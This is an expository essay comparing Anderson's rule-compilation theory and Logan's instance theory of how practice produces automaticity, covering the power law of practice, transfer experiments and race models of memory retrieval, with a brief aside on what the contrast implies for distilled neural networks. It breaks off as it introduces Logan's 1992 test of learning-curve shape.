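# Instance theory and rule compilation: two accounts of how practice produces automaticity, and what they predict for distilled models

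## The question of what practice teaches, as it stood around 1980

A child learning to add works out 4 + 3 by counting off four, then three more. An adult just answers 7. Psychologists have disagreed since about 1980 about how practice produces this change. The adult may still be counting, only much faster than the child and without noticing, or she may have stopped counting and instead remember that 4 + 3 is 7.

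Psychologists call the adult's kind of performance automatic. Automaticity is fast, low-effort performance that comes with practice. It also occurs well outside arithmetic, as when a skilled typist types without searching for the keys. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) gives the example of a driver who sets out for a restaurant, falls into deep conversation and arrives at the office instead.

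Two psychologists gave the answers that have shaped the dispute. John Anderson, at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1982 that practice compiles the steps of a method into faster rules. Gordon Logan, then at the University of Illinois, argued in 1988 that practice adds past solutions to memory until remembering one is faster than working it out. Any theory had to fit the existing findings about practice, but those findings did not settle which of the two accounts was right.

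### Attention and consistent practice

In the 1970s most researchers treated automaticity as a topic in the study of attention. On the usual view, a person has a limited supply of attention, a novice's method uses a lot of it, and with practice the method gradually comes to need none. This would explain why automatic performance is quick and easy, and also why it is hard to stop, since people control what they do by directing their attention. But Logan reports critics' complaint that a "gradual withdrawal of attention" is an empty idea until somebody specifies the mechanism of learning. The adult surely needs less attention for 4 + 3 than the child does, but that is true whether the adult counts quickly or remembers the answer.

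The best-known experiments of the period at least established what sort of practice is needed. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, showed that people come to detect targets automatically when practice is consistent, meaning that a target on one trial is never a distractor on another. When items switched between the two roles, people still searched slowly and with effort, and did worse the more items they had to compare.

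In one of these experiments, four people each memorised a set of four consonants and then watched a rapid series of twenty displays for any member of the set. Each display showed two letters for a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one group of nine consonants and the distractors from another group of nine. Over the first 1,500 trials, the share of targets that people detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. The participants said that they rehearsed the memorised letters hard for roughly the first 600 trials and then stopped noticing that they were doing so.

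After 2,100 trials Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the two groups of letters, so that the old distractors became the targets. Detection fell well below the level of complete beginners. People had needed about 900 trials to reach a 90% hit rate in the original training, and they needed about 2,100 after the swap.

Much of what the participants learned was evidently specific to particular letters. If they had only become better at searching displays in general, the improvement should have carried over, at least in part, to the swapped letters. But the swap is an awkward test because it reversed the roles of old letters instead of introducing new ones. Shiffrin and Schneider's own explanation is that the former targets kept attracting attention after they became distractors, and this interference could have hidden a general gain in skill.

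### The power law of practice

Practice improves performance with surprising regularity. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, both at Carnegie Mellon, made this regularity the subject of the opening chapter of Anderson's collection *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). A plot of the logarithm of the time a person takes to do a task against the logarithm of the number of trials is roughly a straight line. Snoddy had found this in 1926 in people tracing mazes they saw in a mirror, and others had rediscovered it since, but theorists had mostly ignored it. Newell and Rosenbloom knew of only one earlier model that tried to explain the pattern, published by Crossman in 1959.

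The usual form of the law is

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the reaction time, measured from when a problem appears to when the person responds. N is the amount of practice, for example the number of times the person has met the problem. The constant a is the floor, the time that no amount of practice will remove. It presumably includes the time needed to see the problem and press a key. The constant b is the difference between the time on the first trial and the floor, which is the most time that practice could save. The exponent c is the rate of learning. Logan (1992), in *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, puts it between 0.25 and 1 in real data, and usually below 1.

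As a hypothetical example, let a be 500 milliseconds, b be 2,000 milliseconds and c be 0.5. On the first trial N is 1, so the response takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 milliseconds. On the fourth trial N^(−0.5) is one half, so the response takes 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 milliseconds. The time falls to 1,000 milliseconds on the 16th trial, 750 on the 64th and 625 on the 256th. Each fourfold increase in practice halves the time above the 500-millisecond floor. The same halving would take a twofold increase if c were 1 and a sixteenfold increase if c were 0.25.

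So the gains come early and then shrink. Nearly any account of learning would predict that, but the power law makes the stronger claim that each trial also removes a smaller fraction of the excess that remains. If that fraction stayed fixed, the curve would be exponential, and a learner who halved the excess between trial 1 and trial 4 would halve it again by trial 7. The learner in the example doesn't do so until trial 16.

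It was the sheer range of tasks that turned this curve into a requirement. Newell and Rosenbloom reviewed experiments from some fifty years and, according to Logan, found that the law fitted the practice data in all of them. Later researchers added geometry problems, typing and the repetition of sentences. By the time Logan wrote his 1988 paper, he could say that a theory of skill which failed to yield the power law deserved immediate rejection. (The exact shape has since come into dispute: the analyses in *Refining the Law of Practice* favour a delayed exponential curve for most kinds of task.)

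Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, went further, arguing that a law found everywhere points to a single mechanism at work everywhere. They proposed chunking, in which a person joins small patterns into larger ones that can each be handled in one step. They modelled a task in which some of ten lights come on, in any of 1,023 combinations, and the participant presses the matching buttons. At first the model deals with the lights one at a time. Whenever it handles two patterns in succession, it can join them into a chunk, and from then on the pair takes only one step. Small patterns recur often, so the early chunks save time on many trials. Large patterns are rare, so their chunks take longer to acquire and seldom help. Rosenbloom and Newell estimated the model's performance over 72,633 trials and got a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

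That explains why the returns diminish, but it is weaker evidence for chunking than it may appear. If the model had formed a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered all the combinations in three or four passes, far sooner than people do. Rosenbloom and Newell therefore had it form a chunk at only one opportunity in a hundred. Logan later complained that most theories of skill can produce a power function if their builders set them up to do so, but few entail one, and many could just as easily have produced some other curve. His complaint was a general one, but it applies here. Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. The power law could therefore rule out a bad theory, but fitting it was only weak evidence that a theory was right.

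### Old items and new ones

The two possibilities for the adult who answers 7 correspond to two kinds of learning. In item-specific learning, a person improves only on the items she has practised. If the adult has learned that 4 + 3 is 7, this does not help her with 8 + 5. In procedure learning, a person gets better at the method. If the adult has become faster at counting, she will be faster at every sum she solves by counting, including sums she has never seen.

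Speed on the practised items cannot distinguish the two accounts. Two children might practise the same ten sums for a month and both go from about four seconds a sum to about one. The first has learned to count four times as fast, while the second has memorised the ten answers. Their learning curves could match at every point, with the same floor and exponent. Neither a more careful power-law fit nor more practice on the same ten sums would tell the children apart.

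Giving both children a sum of similar size that was not among the ten might show what each has learned. The child who counts faster should need about one second. The child who memorised answers has none to recall for this sum and must count at her old speed, so she should need about four. This is a test of transfer, the effect of practice on unpractised items or tasks. According to Logan, learning that improves the process should transfer to untrained items as well as to trained ones, while learning that attaches answers to items should transfer poorly. *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) describes a long tradition of using such tests to settle the question "What is learned?"

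New items might not decide the matter, for two reasons. A person who spends an hour at a task gets used to the screen and the keys, and this alone will make her somewhat faster on anything the experimenter shows her next, so a small gain on new items is poor evidence that her method has improved. New items can also share parts with old ones. In the task with the lights, someone who had learned to treat two neighbouring lights as a unit would have learned more than a list of answers but less than a method, and she would improve on every combination containing that pair, including combinations she had never seen.

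Failure to transfer can also mislead. Practice might turn a general method into a rule that works only for the trained material, so that responses to new items would be no faster even though a procedure had been learned. Interpreting a transfer test therefore requires knowing how widely each theory predicts its rules or memories will apply, and the theories have not always been clear about this. Both kinds of learning may well occur at once, in which case the useful question is how much each contributes to the gain.

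The same question arises in distillation, in which engineers train a neural network to give a slower procedure's answers directly. The network may have learned a faster form of the procedure or only which answers go with which inputs, and its accuracy on the training inputs could be the same either way.

### Alphabet arithmetic

Ordinary addition is a poor task for studying the change in adults, because they went through it years ago and nobody recorded how often each of them had seen 4 + 3. Experimenters needed a task that adults would start as the child does, with a reliable method but no remembered answers.

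Alphabet arithmetic is such a task. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) asked people to judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. This one is, because C comes two letters after A. The number, here 2, is called the addend. Beginners count, because nearly everyone knows the alphabet in order but hardly anyone knows what E + 5 is. Given E + 5 = K, they step through F, G, H, I and J, compare J with K, and answer "false".

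When beginners count, each additional step adds about 400 to 500 milliseconds to their reaction time, on top of about 1,000 milliseconds for everything else. This increase per step is called the addend slope. At 450 milliseconds per step, a problem with an addend of 2 should take a beginner about 1,900 milliseconds and one with an addend of 5 about 3,250. The number of steps should no longer matter for someone who remembers the answers, so psychologists have interpreted a slope near zero as a sign of retrieval from memory. This evidence is not conclusive, because a person who counted extremely fast would also have a slope near zero.

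In the version that Logan used in his 1988 paper, each participant worked with ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Each letter appeared with each of the addends 2, 3, 4 and 5, once in a true equation and once in a false one, which made eighty problems. The false answers were off by one letter, always in the same direction for a given participant, so A + 2 appeared with D for some people and with B for others. Because the false answers were so close, participants could not rely on a rough estimate and had to count accurately or remember. They saw each problem six times a session for twelve sessions, or seventy-two times in all. Since the experimenter controls every encounter, N in the power law is an exact count for each problem, and the letters left out of the training can supply new items that require the same method.

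## 1982 to 1989, Anderson's theory that practice compiles rules

A beginner at alphabet arithmetic knows the alphabet and can follow an instruction to count along it, but she has no routine for this task. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed that she first relies on general routines, and that practice builds a specialized routine from the steps she takes. He called the theory ACT and ran parts of it as a computer simulation.

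ACT divides knowledge into declarative memory, which contains facts, such as that C comes after B, and procedural memory, which contains production rules. Each rule has the form IF these conditions hold, THEN take this action. The conditions concern the person's current goal and the contents of working memory, the small amount of information she has in mind. When all the conditions match, the rule fires, which counts as one step of thought. Its action might be to write a digit, set a new goal or put a result into working memory, and this change may allow another rule to fire.

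Anderson's example is a set of twelve rules for adding columns of figures. With 614 + 438 + 683, the first three rules to fire only set the goals of working through the columns, starting with the one on the right, and adding in its top digit. Another rule then adds the 4 to a running total of zero. Later firings add the 8 and the 3, bringing the total to 12 and then 15, and a further rule writes the 5 and carries the 1. The rule that adds 4 and 8 uses variables for the digits, so it works for other digits too. It does not contain the fact that 4 + 8 = 12, so the person must retrieve that fact from declarative memory.

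When more than one rule matches, ACT prefers the one with the narrower conditions. The rule that the plural of "man" is "men" therefore beats the rule to add an "s", provided the narrower rule is retrieved in time. How soon it is retrieved depends on its strength, a number that rises whenever the rule works. Anderson thought this might explain why irregular forms tend to belong to common words, and why children for a time get them right only sometimes.

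### Why a beginner is slow

According to Anderson, people learning a new skill store the instruction as facts, not directly as rules for the skill, and act on those facts using general rules they already have, such as rules for working down a list. He calls this interpretation, after interpreters, the computer programs that read another program as data and carry it out.

Anderson watched three high school students do this with geometry proofs. Their textbook gave one worked proof and listed the reasons that can justify a line (it is given, or it follows from a definition, postulate or theorem), but did not explain how to choose among them. In his simulation, general rules go to the first line, set the goal of finding a reason, take the first reason on the list, look for the line among the givens and pass the success result back to the earlier goals. Rules fire eight times to write "given"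 next to a line that appears among the givens.

Interpretation is slow partly because the person has to keep retrieving the instructions, and partly because general rules take very small steps so that they suit many tasks. Holding the instructions in mind also leads to mistakes. The first time one student needed the postulate that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match, he recited it, matched it to the diagram piece by piece and had to go back and check the wording. Four problems later, he saw almost at once that it applied and no longer recited it.

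Anderson thought the slow start was justified, because a rule controls behaviour directly and a bad one can do a lot of damage. Suppose a gullible child hears that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. A child who turned this into a rule would never try to achieve anything again, while one who stored it as a fact would soon run into contradictions and mark it as false.

### How compilation shortens the method

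Knowledge compilation is Anderson's name for the change from interpreted facts to task-specific rules. It has two parts, composition and proceduralization, and he explains both with the example of dialling a telephone number. The beginner has two general rules:

- IF the goal is to dial a number and *d* is its first digit, THEN dial *d*.
- IF the goal is to dial a number, *d* is the digit just dialled and *e* comes next, THEN dial *e*.

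Composition merges rules that fire one after the other. Here it produces a rule that dials the first two digits together:

- IF the goal is to dial a number, *d* is its first digit and *e* comes next, THEN dial *d* and then *e*.

This merged rule still works for any telephone number, and the person still has to retrieve the number and hold it in mind. Proceduralization removes that need by writing the retrieved fact into the rule. Someone who keeps dialling Mary's number, 432-2815, ends up with:

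- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

Further merging eventually produces a single rule that dials all seven digits. If every pair of neighbouring rules merges in each round, dialling takes seven firings at first, then four (three pairs and one left over), then two, then one. If a task starts with K steps and each round leaves a fraction α of them, K × αⁿ steps remain after n rounds. When α is one half, a 32-step task goes to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. When merging sometimes fails, α is larger and the number of steps falls more slowly.

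Besides the gain in speed, the theory explains why the steps run together and why the learner stops reciting the instructions. One rule replaces several, and applying it no longer requires holding the instructions in working memory. This frees working memory for a second task, which is much of what people mean when they call a skill automatic.

Anderson let composition merge two rules only if they shared a chain of goals. Such rules could merge even if an unrelated rule fired between them. Without this restriction, composition would merge whatever happened in succession. If a child doing sums heard the teacher's footsteps between two steps of the method, the footsteps would become part of the child's procedure for arithmetic.

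Merging can also make people worse at a problem. In work from 1942 onwards, Luchins gave people a series of geometry problems that all required proving two triangles congruent, then one with a much simpler proof. They tended to use congruent triangles anyway, while people who had not done the series were more likely to find the simple proof. Anderson argues that practice on the series merged the whole triangle method into one strong rule, which people could then apply instead of the rule for the simple proof.

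Half a dozen problems are enough to produce this effect, whereas people need hundreds of trials to detect particular letters automatically. Anderson concluded that composition is quick and that proceduralization, which commits a rule to particular material, is slow. The comparison is loose, since the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways. But the difference in pace matters for transfer, because composition alone leaves a rule general.

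### Strengthening, generalization and discrimination

A compiled rule keeps changing with use. In Anderson's simulation, a new rule starts with a strength of 0.1 and gains 0.025 each time it applies. When feedback shows that the rule was wrong, it loses a fixed proportion of its strength, so one error can undo many successes. Stronger rules fire sooner, so a person keeps getting faster even after there are no steps left to merge.

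Generalization makes rules broader. A child who has one rule for saying "my coat" and another for "my ball" can compare them and form a third, which puts "my" before the name of anything she owns. The new rule gains strength whenever one of the narrower rules succeeds, so it can become strong enough to use on objects she has never mentioned.

Discrimination makes rules narrower. Suppose a child adds "s" to every verb in the present tense, and somebody corrects her when the subject is plural. She compares the failure with an earlier success, notices that the subjects differed in number, and adds a condition to the rule. She may pick the wrong difference, such as the number of the object. The old rule and the new ones stay in memory, and their later successes and failures determine which she uses.

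### Where the power law comes from

If a round of merging happened on every trial, composition would produce an exponential learning curve instead of a power function. Anderson therefore proposed that each round is harder to reach than the one before.

A merged rule has more conditions than the rules that went into it, and they must all be in working memory at once. Anderson assumed that the memory needed for round i grows exponentially, as GHⁱ, where G and H are constants and H is greater than 1. He also assumed that practice increases the amount of task information a person can keep active, but only as a power function, QNʳ. N is the number of practice trials, Q is a constant and r lies between 0 and 1. A round becomes possible when the available memory reaches the amount needed. Leaving out a constant for the threshold of activation, this gives

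GHⁱ = QNʳ, and therefore i = (r log N + log(Q/G)) / log H

So the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of practice. If each round leaves a fraction f of the steps, the number of steps is a power function of practice N, proportional to N^(−k), where k = r log(1/f) / log H.

If, to use made-up values, r is 0.5, H is 2 and f is one half, each round needs twice the memory of the last, and doubling the memory takes four times as much practice. A method with 32 steps on the first trial then has 16 on the fourth, 8 on the 16th and 4 on the 64th.

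Practice also makes each step faster. The time a rule takes to fire has a fixed part and a part inversely proportional to the rule's strength. If strength rose by one unit per trial, the second part would fall as 1/N over N trials, which is steeper than in most real data. Anderson therefore added forgetting. When earlier gains in strength fade at a rate d, total strength grows roughly as N^(1−d), and the variable part of the firing time falls as N^(−(1−d)). Total time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so their exponents add if the floor on each is ignored.

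Neves and Anderson tested this in 1981 with an invented system of logic. Three people gave reasons for the lines of ten-line proofs, using a computer that showed earlier lines, givens and postulates only on request. The first problem took about 25 minutes. After 90 problems, or about ten hours of practice, they often needed less than two minutes. The number of requests fell as a power function with an exponent of 0.346, and the time per request fell with an exponent of 0.198, so total time fell with an exponent of about 0.54.

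The result fits the theory, but people could also have made fewer requests because they had memorized the nine postulates. Anderson assumed that the number of rules firing per request stays constant, but admitted that one could challenge this. Logan's complaint about theories that can be set up to yield a power function also applies to the derivation, since Anderson assumed that memory grows as a power of practice.

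Newell and Rosenbloom's chunking theory is a rival explanation of the power law in which practice also builds larger units. Its learning curve flattens because large patterns are rare, whereas Anderson's flattens because large rules strain working memory. Chunking has the advantage of needing only one mechanism. Anderson wanted a second because people keep improving at choices that take less than half a second. Only about ten steps fit in that time, and removing them one by one would not produce smooth improvement over long practice. If he is right about the number of steps, this counts against any theory in which practice only merges steps.

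### What compiled rules predict for new problems

In Anderson's theory, practice improves particular rules, so it should help with any problem that uses those rules, including problems the person has never seen, but help little with problems that need different rules.

In alphabet arithmetic, a learner might merge two counting steps into a rule for finding the letter two places on from any letter. She could use it for both A + 2 and M + 2, so practice on one should make her faster at the other. But proceduralization could narrow this rule to IF the task is to add 2 to A, THEN the answer is C. The narrower rule does not apply to M + 2, and it would be very hard to distinguish from a plain memory that A + 2 is C. Anderson's theory is therefore compatible with good transfer to new letters or almost none, depending on how far proceduralization has gone. If he was right that proceduralization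 is slow, transfer should be good early in practice and poorer later.

Anderson found large gains from one problem to the next in people learning LISP, a programming language. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) describes a student who had to write a function called FIRST, which returns the first item of a list. She worked by analogy, copying the layout of a sample function that converts temperatures. The sample misled her into putting an extra pair of brackets around the function's input, a mistake that more than half of the students in a computer tutoring program also made. After she got it right, Anderson's simulation of her work compiled two rules, one for laying out a function of one variable and one for writing its input.

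Students in the tutoring program then wrote SECOND, which returns the second item. SECOND is more complex but has the same layout. The median number of layout errors fell from two to none, and the median time to type the layout fell from 237 seconds to 96. For the function's input, errors fell from three to none and the time fell from 96 seconds to 26.

Remembering the finished answer could not have produced these gains on its own, because SECOND needs a different answer. But the students could have remembered their solution to FIRST and adapted it, just as they had adapted the temperature function, and having a closer example to copy from would have saved them time and errors. The experiment shows that the students carried over something useful from a single problem, but not that it was a rule.

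### The text-editor experiment

A better test would predict the amount of transfer in advance. Edward Thorndike proposed in the early twentieth century that skills transfer to the extent that they share elements, but he never made clear what counted as an element. The US National Academies point out that observing transfer first and then inferring which elements must have been identical is circular. Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, used the production rule as the element, so they could write out the rules for two tasks and count how many the tasks had in common. Their 1989 book also includes the experiment.

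Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, describes the text-editor experiment in detail. The participants were secretarial students who could type well but had never used a text editor. For three hours a day over six days, they made the changes marked on printed pages, six to a page. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line at a time and require a typed command for each change. The third, Emacs, was a screen editor, in which the user moves a cursor around a page of text. One group used Emacs throughout. Others spent four days on one line editor, or two days on each, before using Emacs for the last two days. A control group only typed.

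Singley and Anderson measured transfer as a percentage of the gain that people would have made by practising the new editor all along:

transfer = 100 × (first-day time − time after switching) / (first-day time − time after practice on the same editor)

Beginners took 115 seconds per change with ED, the new editor, on the first day. On the third day, people who switched to ED after two days of EDT took 46 seconds, and people who had used ED from the start took 44. Two days with EDT had therefore cut the time by 69 seconds, compared with 71 for two days with ED itself, so the transfer is 69/71, or 97%.

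To predict these percentages, Singley and Anderson wrote production rules for each editor and calculated the proportion that the old and new editors shared, giving more weight to rules that people use often. In a simplified example, if a change in the new editor takes 20 rule firings and 15 of them involve rules the old editor also needs, the predicted transfer is 75%. They compared the predictions with the time people spent planning, because most of the learning took place there and much less in the typing.

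| Part of the task | Change of editor | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% |
| Finding the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% |

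The 105% means that people who switched to EDT did slightly better than those who had used it from the start. As predicted, there was more transfer between the line editors than from a line editor to Emacs. But the predictions are too low in every row, and for Emacs they account for only about half of the transfer.

Taatgen's explanation is that whole production rules are too large a unit. To delete a line, the user types a full stop and "d" in ED, "d" alone in EDT, and control-k in Emacs. Only the keys differ, and he thinks people can reuse the rest of the step. When he broke the rules into smaller pieces, his model predicted 66% and 57% for the two Emacs rows, much closer to the observed values. However, he built the model after seeing the results, so the better fit is weaker support than a successful advance prediction. People may also have become used to marked-up pages and to working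 at a computer.

*Transfer between text editors* (1987) describes a successful test of a related model that also counted shared rules. The model predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in the order of their commands. In one, the user named the action before the text to be acted on, and in the other, the text came first.

These experiments are good evidence that practice can improve a method, since someone who had only memorised ED's keystrokes would gain little from them in EDT. But text editing gives people much less chance to memorise answers than alphabet arithmetic does. Anderson later changed his account of where rules come from. *ACT* (Anderson, 1996) describes a successor theory, ACT-R, in which people form rules from worked examples.

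## 1988 to 1992, Logan's theory that practice stores instances

In Anderson's theory, someone who has practised a task still follows a method, though a much shorter one than a beginner's. Logan proposed in 1988 that practised people instead remember the answers. A beginner starts with a general algorithm, Logan's term for any step-by-step method that can do the task, such as counting. Each time she solves a problem, she stores the solution in memory. If the problem comes up again, she can run the algorithm or use the remembered answer, and after enough repetitions she always uses the remembered answer.

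Logan calls performance automatic when a person retrieves a past solution in a single step. By this definition, a person can be automatic at one sum but not the next, and on the tenth trial as well as the ten-thousandth. Practice adds solutions to memory without the algorithm or the process of remembering needing to improve. Logan therefore thought that beginners are slow because they lack knowledge, whereas the usual view was that they are short of attention.

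### Three assumptions about memory

The theory rests on three assumptions:

- Obligatory encoding: paying attention to an item is enough to store it in memory.
- Obligatory retrieval: paying attention to an item is enough to bring back whatever memory associates with it.
- Instance representation: memory stores and retrieves each encounter with an item separately.

The evidence for the first assumption is that people learn a lot without meaning to. Their memory for items they merely attended to is usually closer to that of people who tried to learn them than to chance. Logan did not claim that people store everything equally well, and they remember less when a second task divides their attention. He supported the second assumption with the Stroop effect. People are slower to name the colour of red ink when it spells BLUE, although they have no reason to read the word.

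The third assumption, which gives the theory its name, is that each encounter is stored separately as an instance. An instance records the person's goal, the item, how she interpreted it and her response. Someone who has solved A + 2 = C thirty times has thirty of these records, or traces. In a strength theory, she would instead have a single link between the problem and the answer, and each success would strengthen it. Anderson's rules gain strength this way. Logan noted that strength alone had already failed to explain some findings about memory and categorization, which gave him reason to try separate traces for skills too.

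### Why more memories mean a faster answer

Logan modelled retrieval as a race. When a familiar item appears, the person starts to retrieve every trace of it at once. Each trace takes a random amount of time to arrive, and the person can respond as soon as the first one does. An extra trace sometimes arrives before all the others, and it never slows them down. But the faster the current winner, the less likely another trace is to beat it, so response time falls quickly at first and then more slowly with practice.

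The mathematics gives the exact form of the curve. Suppose that the time T needed to retrieve one trace follows a Weibull distribution. The probability that retrieval takes longer than t is then

P(T > t) = exp(−(t/θ)^k)

The scale θ stretches or shrinks all the times together, and k determines the shape of the distribution. When k is 1, very short times are the most common. When k is about 3.6, the distribution looks like a bell curve. Between those values, it has a long tail of slow times, as real reaction times do.

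The fastest of N traces takes longer than t only if all N of them do. If the traces are independent, the probability of this is the single-trace probability multiplied by itself N times:

P(fastest > t) = exp(−N(t/θ)^k) = exp(−(t/(θN^(−1/k)))^k)

This is another Weibull distribution with the same shape k and scale θN^(−1/k). Its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times vary) are proportional to its scale, so both fall as power functions of practice with the same exponent, 1/k.

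For example, if the scale θ is 800 milliseconds and k is 2, the mean is about 709 milliseconds (0.886θ) and the standard deviation is about 370 milliseconds (0.463θ).

| Traces (N) | Scale (ms) | Mean (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 709 | 371 |
| 4 | 400 | 354 | 185 |
| 16 | 200 | 177 | 93 |

When k is 2, quadrupling the number of traces halves the retrieval time but leaves the minimum response time unchanged. Exponents in practice data usually range from 0.25 to 1, corresponding to k values from 4 down to 1.

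Logan chose the Weibull partly for convenience, but also because of a theorem about minimums. Just as averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve, the minimum of many draws tends towards a Weibull for a wide class of distributions whose values cannot fall below zero. So even if single retrieval times follow some other distribution, enough practice should produce a power function. This gave the power law a stronger basis than it had in Anderson's theory, where it depended on an assumption about how working memory grows. Logan's theory also made a prediction about variability, which rival theories largely did not address.

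The derivation still requires the traces to be independent and to have the same distribution of retrieval times, though the second requirement can be loosened somewhat. Logan's 1992 paper includes a proof that, given enough traces, the power function still holds when the distributions differ in scale, and simulations in which it held when they differed in shape as well.

He had also considered an exponential distribution, which is the Weibull with k equal to 1. It makes the exponent 1 and the mean equal to the standard deviation, and neither is true of most data. In 1988 he suggested that imperfect memory could lower the exponent. But if a person keeps a fixed proportion p of her encounters, N becomes pN, which changes only the multiplier of the power function. The Weibull is a better solution because changing k changes the exponent.

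### The race against the algorithm

The algorithm is also in the race. On each trial, the person starts to work out the answer while trying to retrieve it from memory, and gives whichever answer comes first. In the simplest case, the finishing times of the algorithm and of every trace have exponential distributions with the same mean. After N earlier encounters, the algorithm wins with probability 1/(N + 1), which is half the time after one encounter and one time in ten after nine.

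Strictly speaking, adding the algorithm invalidates the derivation, because its finishing times need not have the same distribution as the retrieval times. Logan ran simulations to see how much this matters. He gave the algorithm an average time of 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 80, 120 or 160. Each of the nine combinations raced against memories that took 400 or 500 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100. On the nth presentation of an item, the simulated reaction time was the smallest of one draw for the algorithm and n − 1 draws for memory. He simulated up to 32 presentations, with 240 trials at each.

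Power functions still fitted both the means and the standard deviations very well, even when Logan required them to share an exponent. But the race changed the exponent, which was about 0.3 for memory alone and ranged from 0.16 to 0.55 with an algorithm in the race. The exponent of a real learning curve is therefore an unreliable guide to how memory retrieval behaves, at least while the algorithm still sometimes wins.

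On average across all conditions, the algorithm finished first in 21% of the races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. Slower memories took longer to dominate, and after 32 presentations the 500-millisecond memories finished first 76% of the time, compared with 93% for the 400-millisecond ones. A person may also decide at some point to rely on memory alone.

The simulations also show how the number of steps can come to have little effect on reaction time. At the first presentation, the slowest algorithm took 97 milliseconds longer than the fastest. By the 32nd, the difference in reaction time was only 15 milliseconds, although neither algorithm had changed. If the slow algorithm had four more items to search through than the fast one, the search time per item would appear to fall from 24 milliseconds to about 4. In the same way, the addend slope in alphabet arithmetic could fall almost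 to zero even if a person counts no faster than on her first day.

Some of these changes happen within a few dozen trials, but Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed thousands to detect letters automatically. Logan thought that arrays of letters might be hard to remember, and that plotting learning against sessions instead of encounters with each item makes it look slow. He also accepted that practice searching displays teaches people where to direct their attention, which his theory does not cover.

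The race explains why practised tasks combine easily with others differently from Anderson's theory, in which compilation frees working memory. Logan argued that a second task that disrupts counting need not disrupt remembering, so the interference disappears when people switch from counting to remembering. Practice could even make interference worse if the second task disrupts remembering but not the algorithm. This prediction is not firm because, as Logan pointed out, a practised person can do the task either way and might avoid the interference by using the method that still works.

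### Repeated words and new words

Logan first tested the theory with lexical decision, a task in which people press one key if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. In his first experiment, 24 people saw the same ten words and ten nonwords in each of 16 blocks of trials. They also did 16 blocks in which every string was new. If practice had improved the process of recognizing words, responses to the new strings should have improved as much as responses to the repeated ones.

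Reaction times fell slightly for new strings and much more for repeated ones. On the fitted curves, reaction times for repeated words fell from about 586 milliseconds on the first presentation to about 498 on the sixteenth, and those for repeated nonwords fell from about 698 to about 527.

People might have improved on nonwords by answering "nonword" whenever they failed to recognize a word, a default that would come sooner as they got quicker at the words. They might also have behaved differently in blocks where they knew the strings. In a second experiment, with 26 people, Logan therefore mixed new strings with strings that appeared up to ten times in the same block. People responded faster to repeated nonwords than to new words, which they could not have done by default. Strings that appeared more often had also appeared closer together, so a third experiment, with 32 people, kept the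 average gap between repetitions constant. The benefit of repetition remained, and it made no difference whether the average gap was 12 strings or 24.

These results are strong evidence that people learned about particular strings, but weaker evidence about skills in general. Adults have been recognizing words for most of their lives, so they probably had little room to improve, and word recognition has no obvious series of steps for practice to merge. Logan's theory should do well in such a task, which offers little opportunity for the kind of learning Anderson's theory describes. Logan also fitted his theory to alphabet arithmetic, where the starting method is slow and has several steps, and people again did poorly with letters they had not practised.

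The prediction about variability also held in all three experiments, since power functions with a shared exponent fitted both the means and the standard deviations. But this was a weak test. When Logan allowed separate exponents for repeated words in the first experiment, they came out at 0.70 for the mean and 1.06 for the standard deviation, and the fit was no better, so those data cannot show that the exponents are equal.

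### One strong link or many separate traces

Item-specific learning does not prove that people store separate instances. Each repetition could instead strengthen a link between an item and its answer, which would also help only with that item. Logan tried to distinguish these explanations in his fifth experiment.

Logan showed 48 people three kinds of five-letter strings: words, pronounceable nonwords and unpronounceable nonwords. Some people always judged whether the string was a word, and others always judged whether it was pronounceable. The remaining two groups switched between the two questions each time a string reappeared. Strings appeared 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Afterwards, everyone saw the old strings mixed with new ones and estimated how often each had appeared.

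If a string has one strength, and different interpretations of it cancel each other out, switching between questions should leave little strength behind. People should then gain little speed and have a poor idea of how often they saw the string. If people store each encounter separately, switching could still spoil the speed-up, because the retrieved traces would disagree or only some of them would suit the current question. But people could still use all the traces to judge frequency.

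Among people who started with the word question, those who switched gained less speed than those who did not, but their frequency estimates were as good, if anything slightly better. The result was less clear for the two groups that started with the pronunciation question. Among them, switching reduced the gain only for pronounceable nonwords, the only strings for which the right answer changes with the question, and the difference shrank after ten or eleven presentations. Logan based his conclusion on the first comparison, which involved 24 people.

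This is good evidence against theories in which inconsistent practice erases what a person has learned about an item, but it does not rule out other strength theories. Logan mentioned a version in which each interpretation has its own strength, and another in which a person uses a strength to respond quickly and separate traces to judge frequency. He preferred the simpler theory without strengths, since separate traces can explain both results, and he thought it was up to strength theorists to show that strengths were needed. Anderson's theory already had a declarative memory alongside its rules, so it could largely accommodate the finding that people remember individual encounters.

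### The shape of the learning curve

In 1992 Logan tested a riskier prediction. In the derivation, the same number k determines both how reaction times are spread out at any one stage of practice and how steeply they fall from one stage to the next. The shape of a person's reaction-time distribution should therefore predict the shape of her learning curve, a connection that no other theory made.

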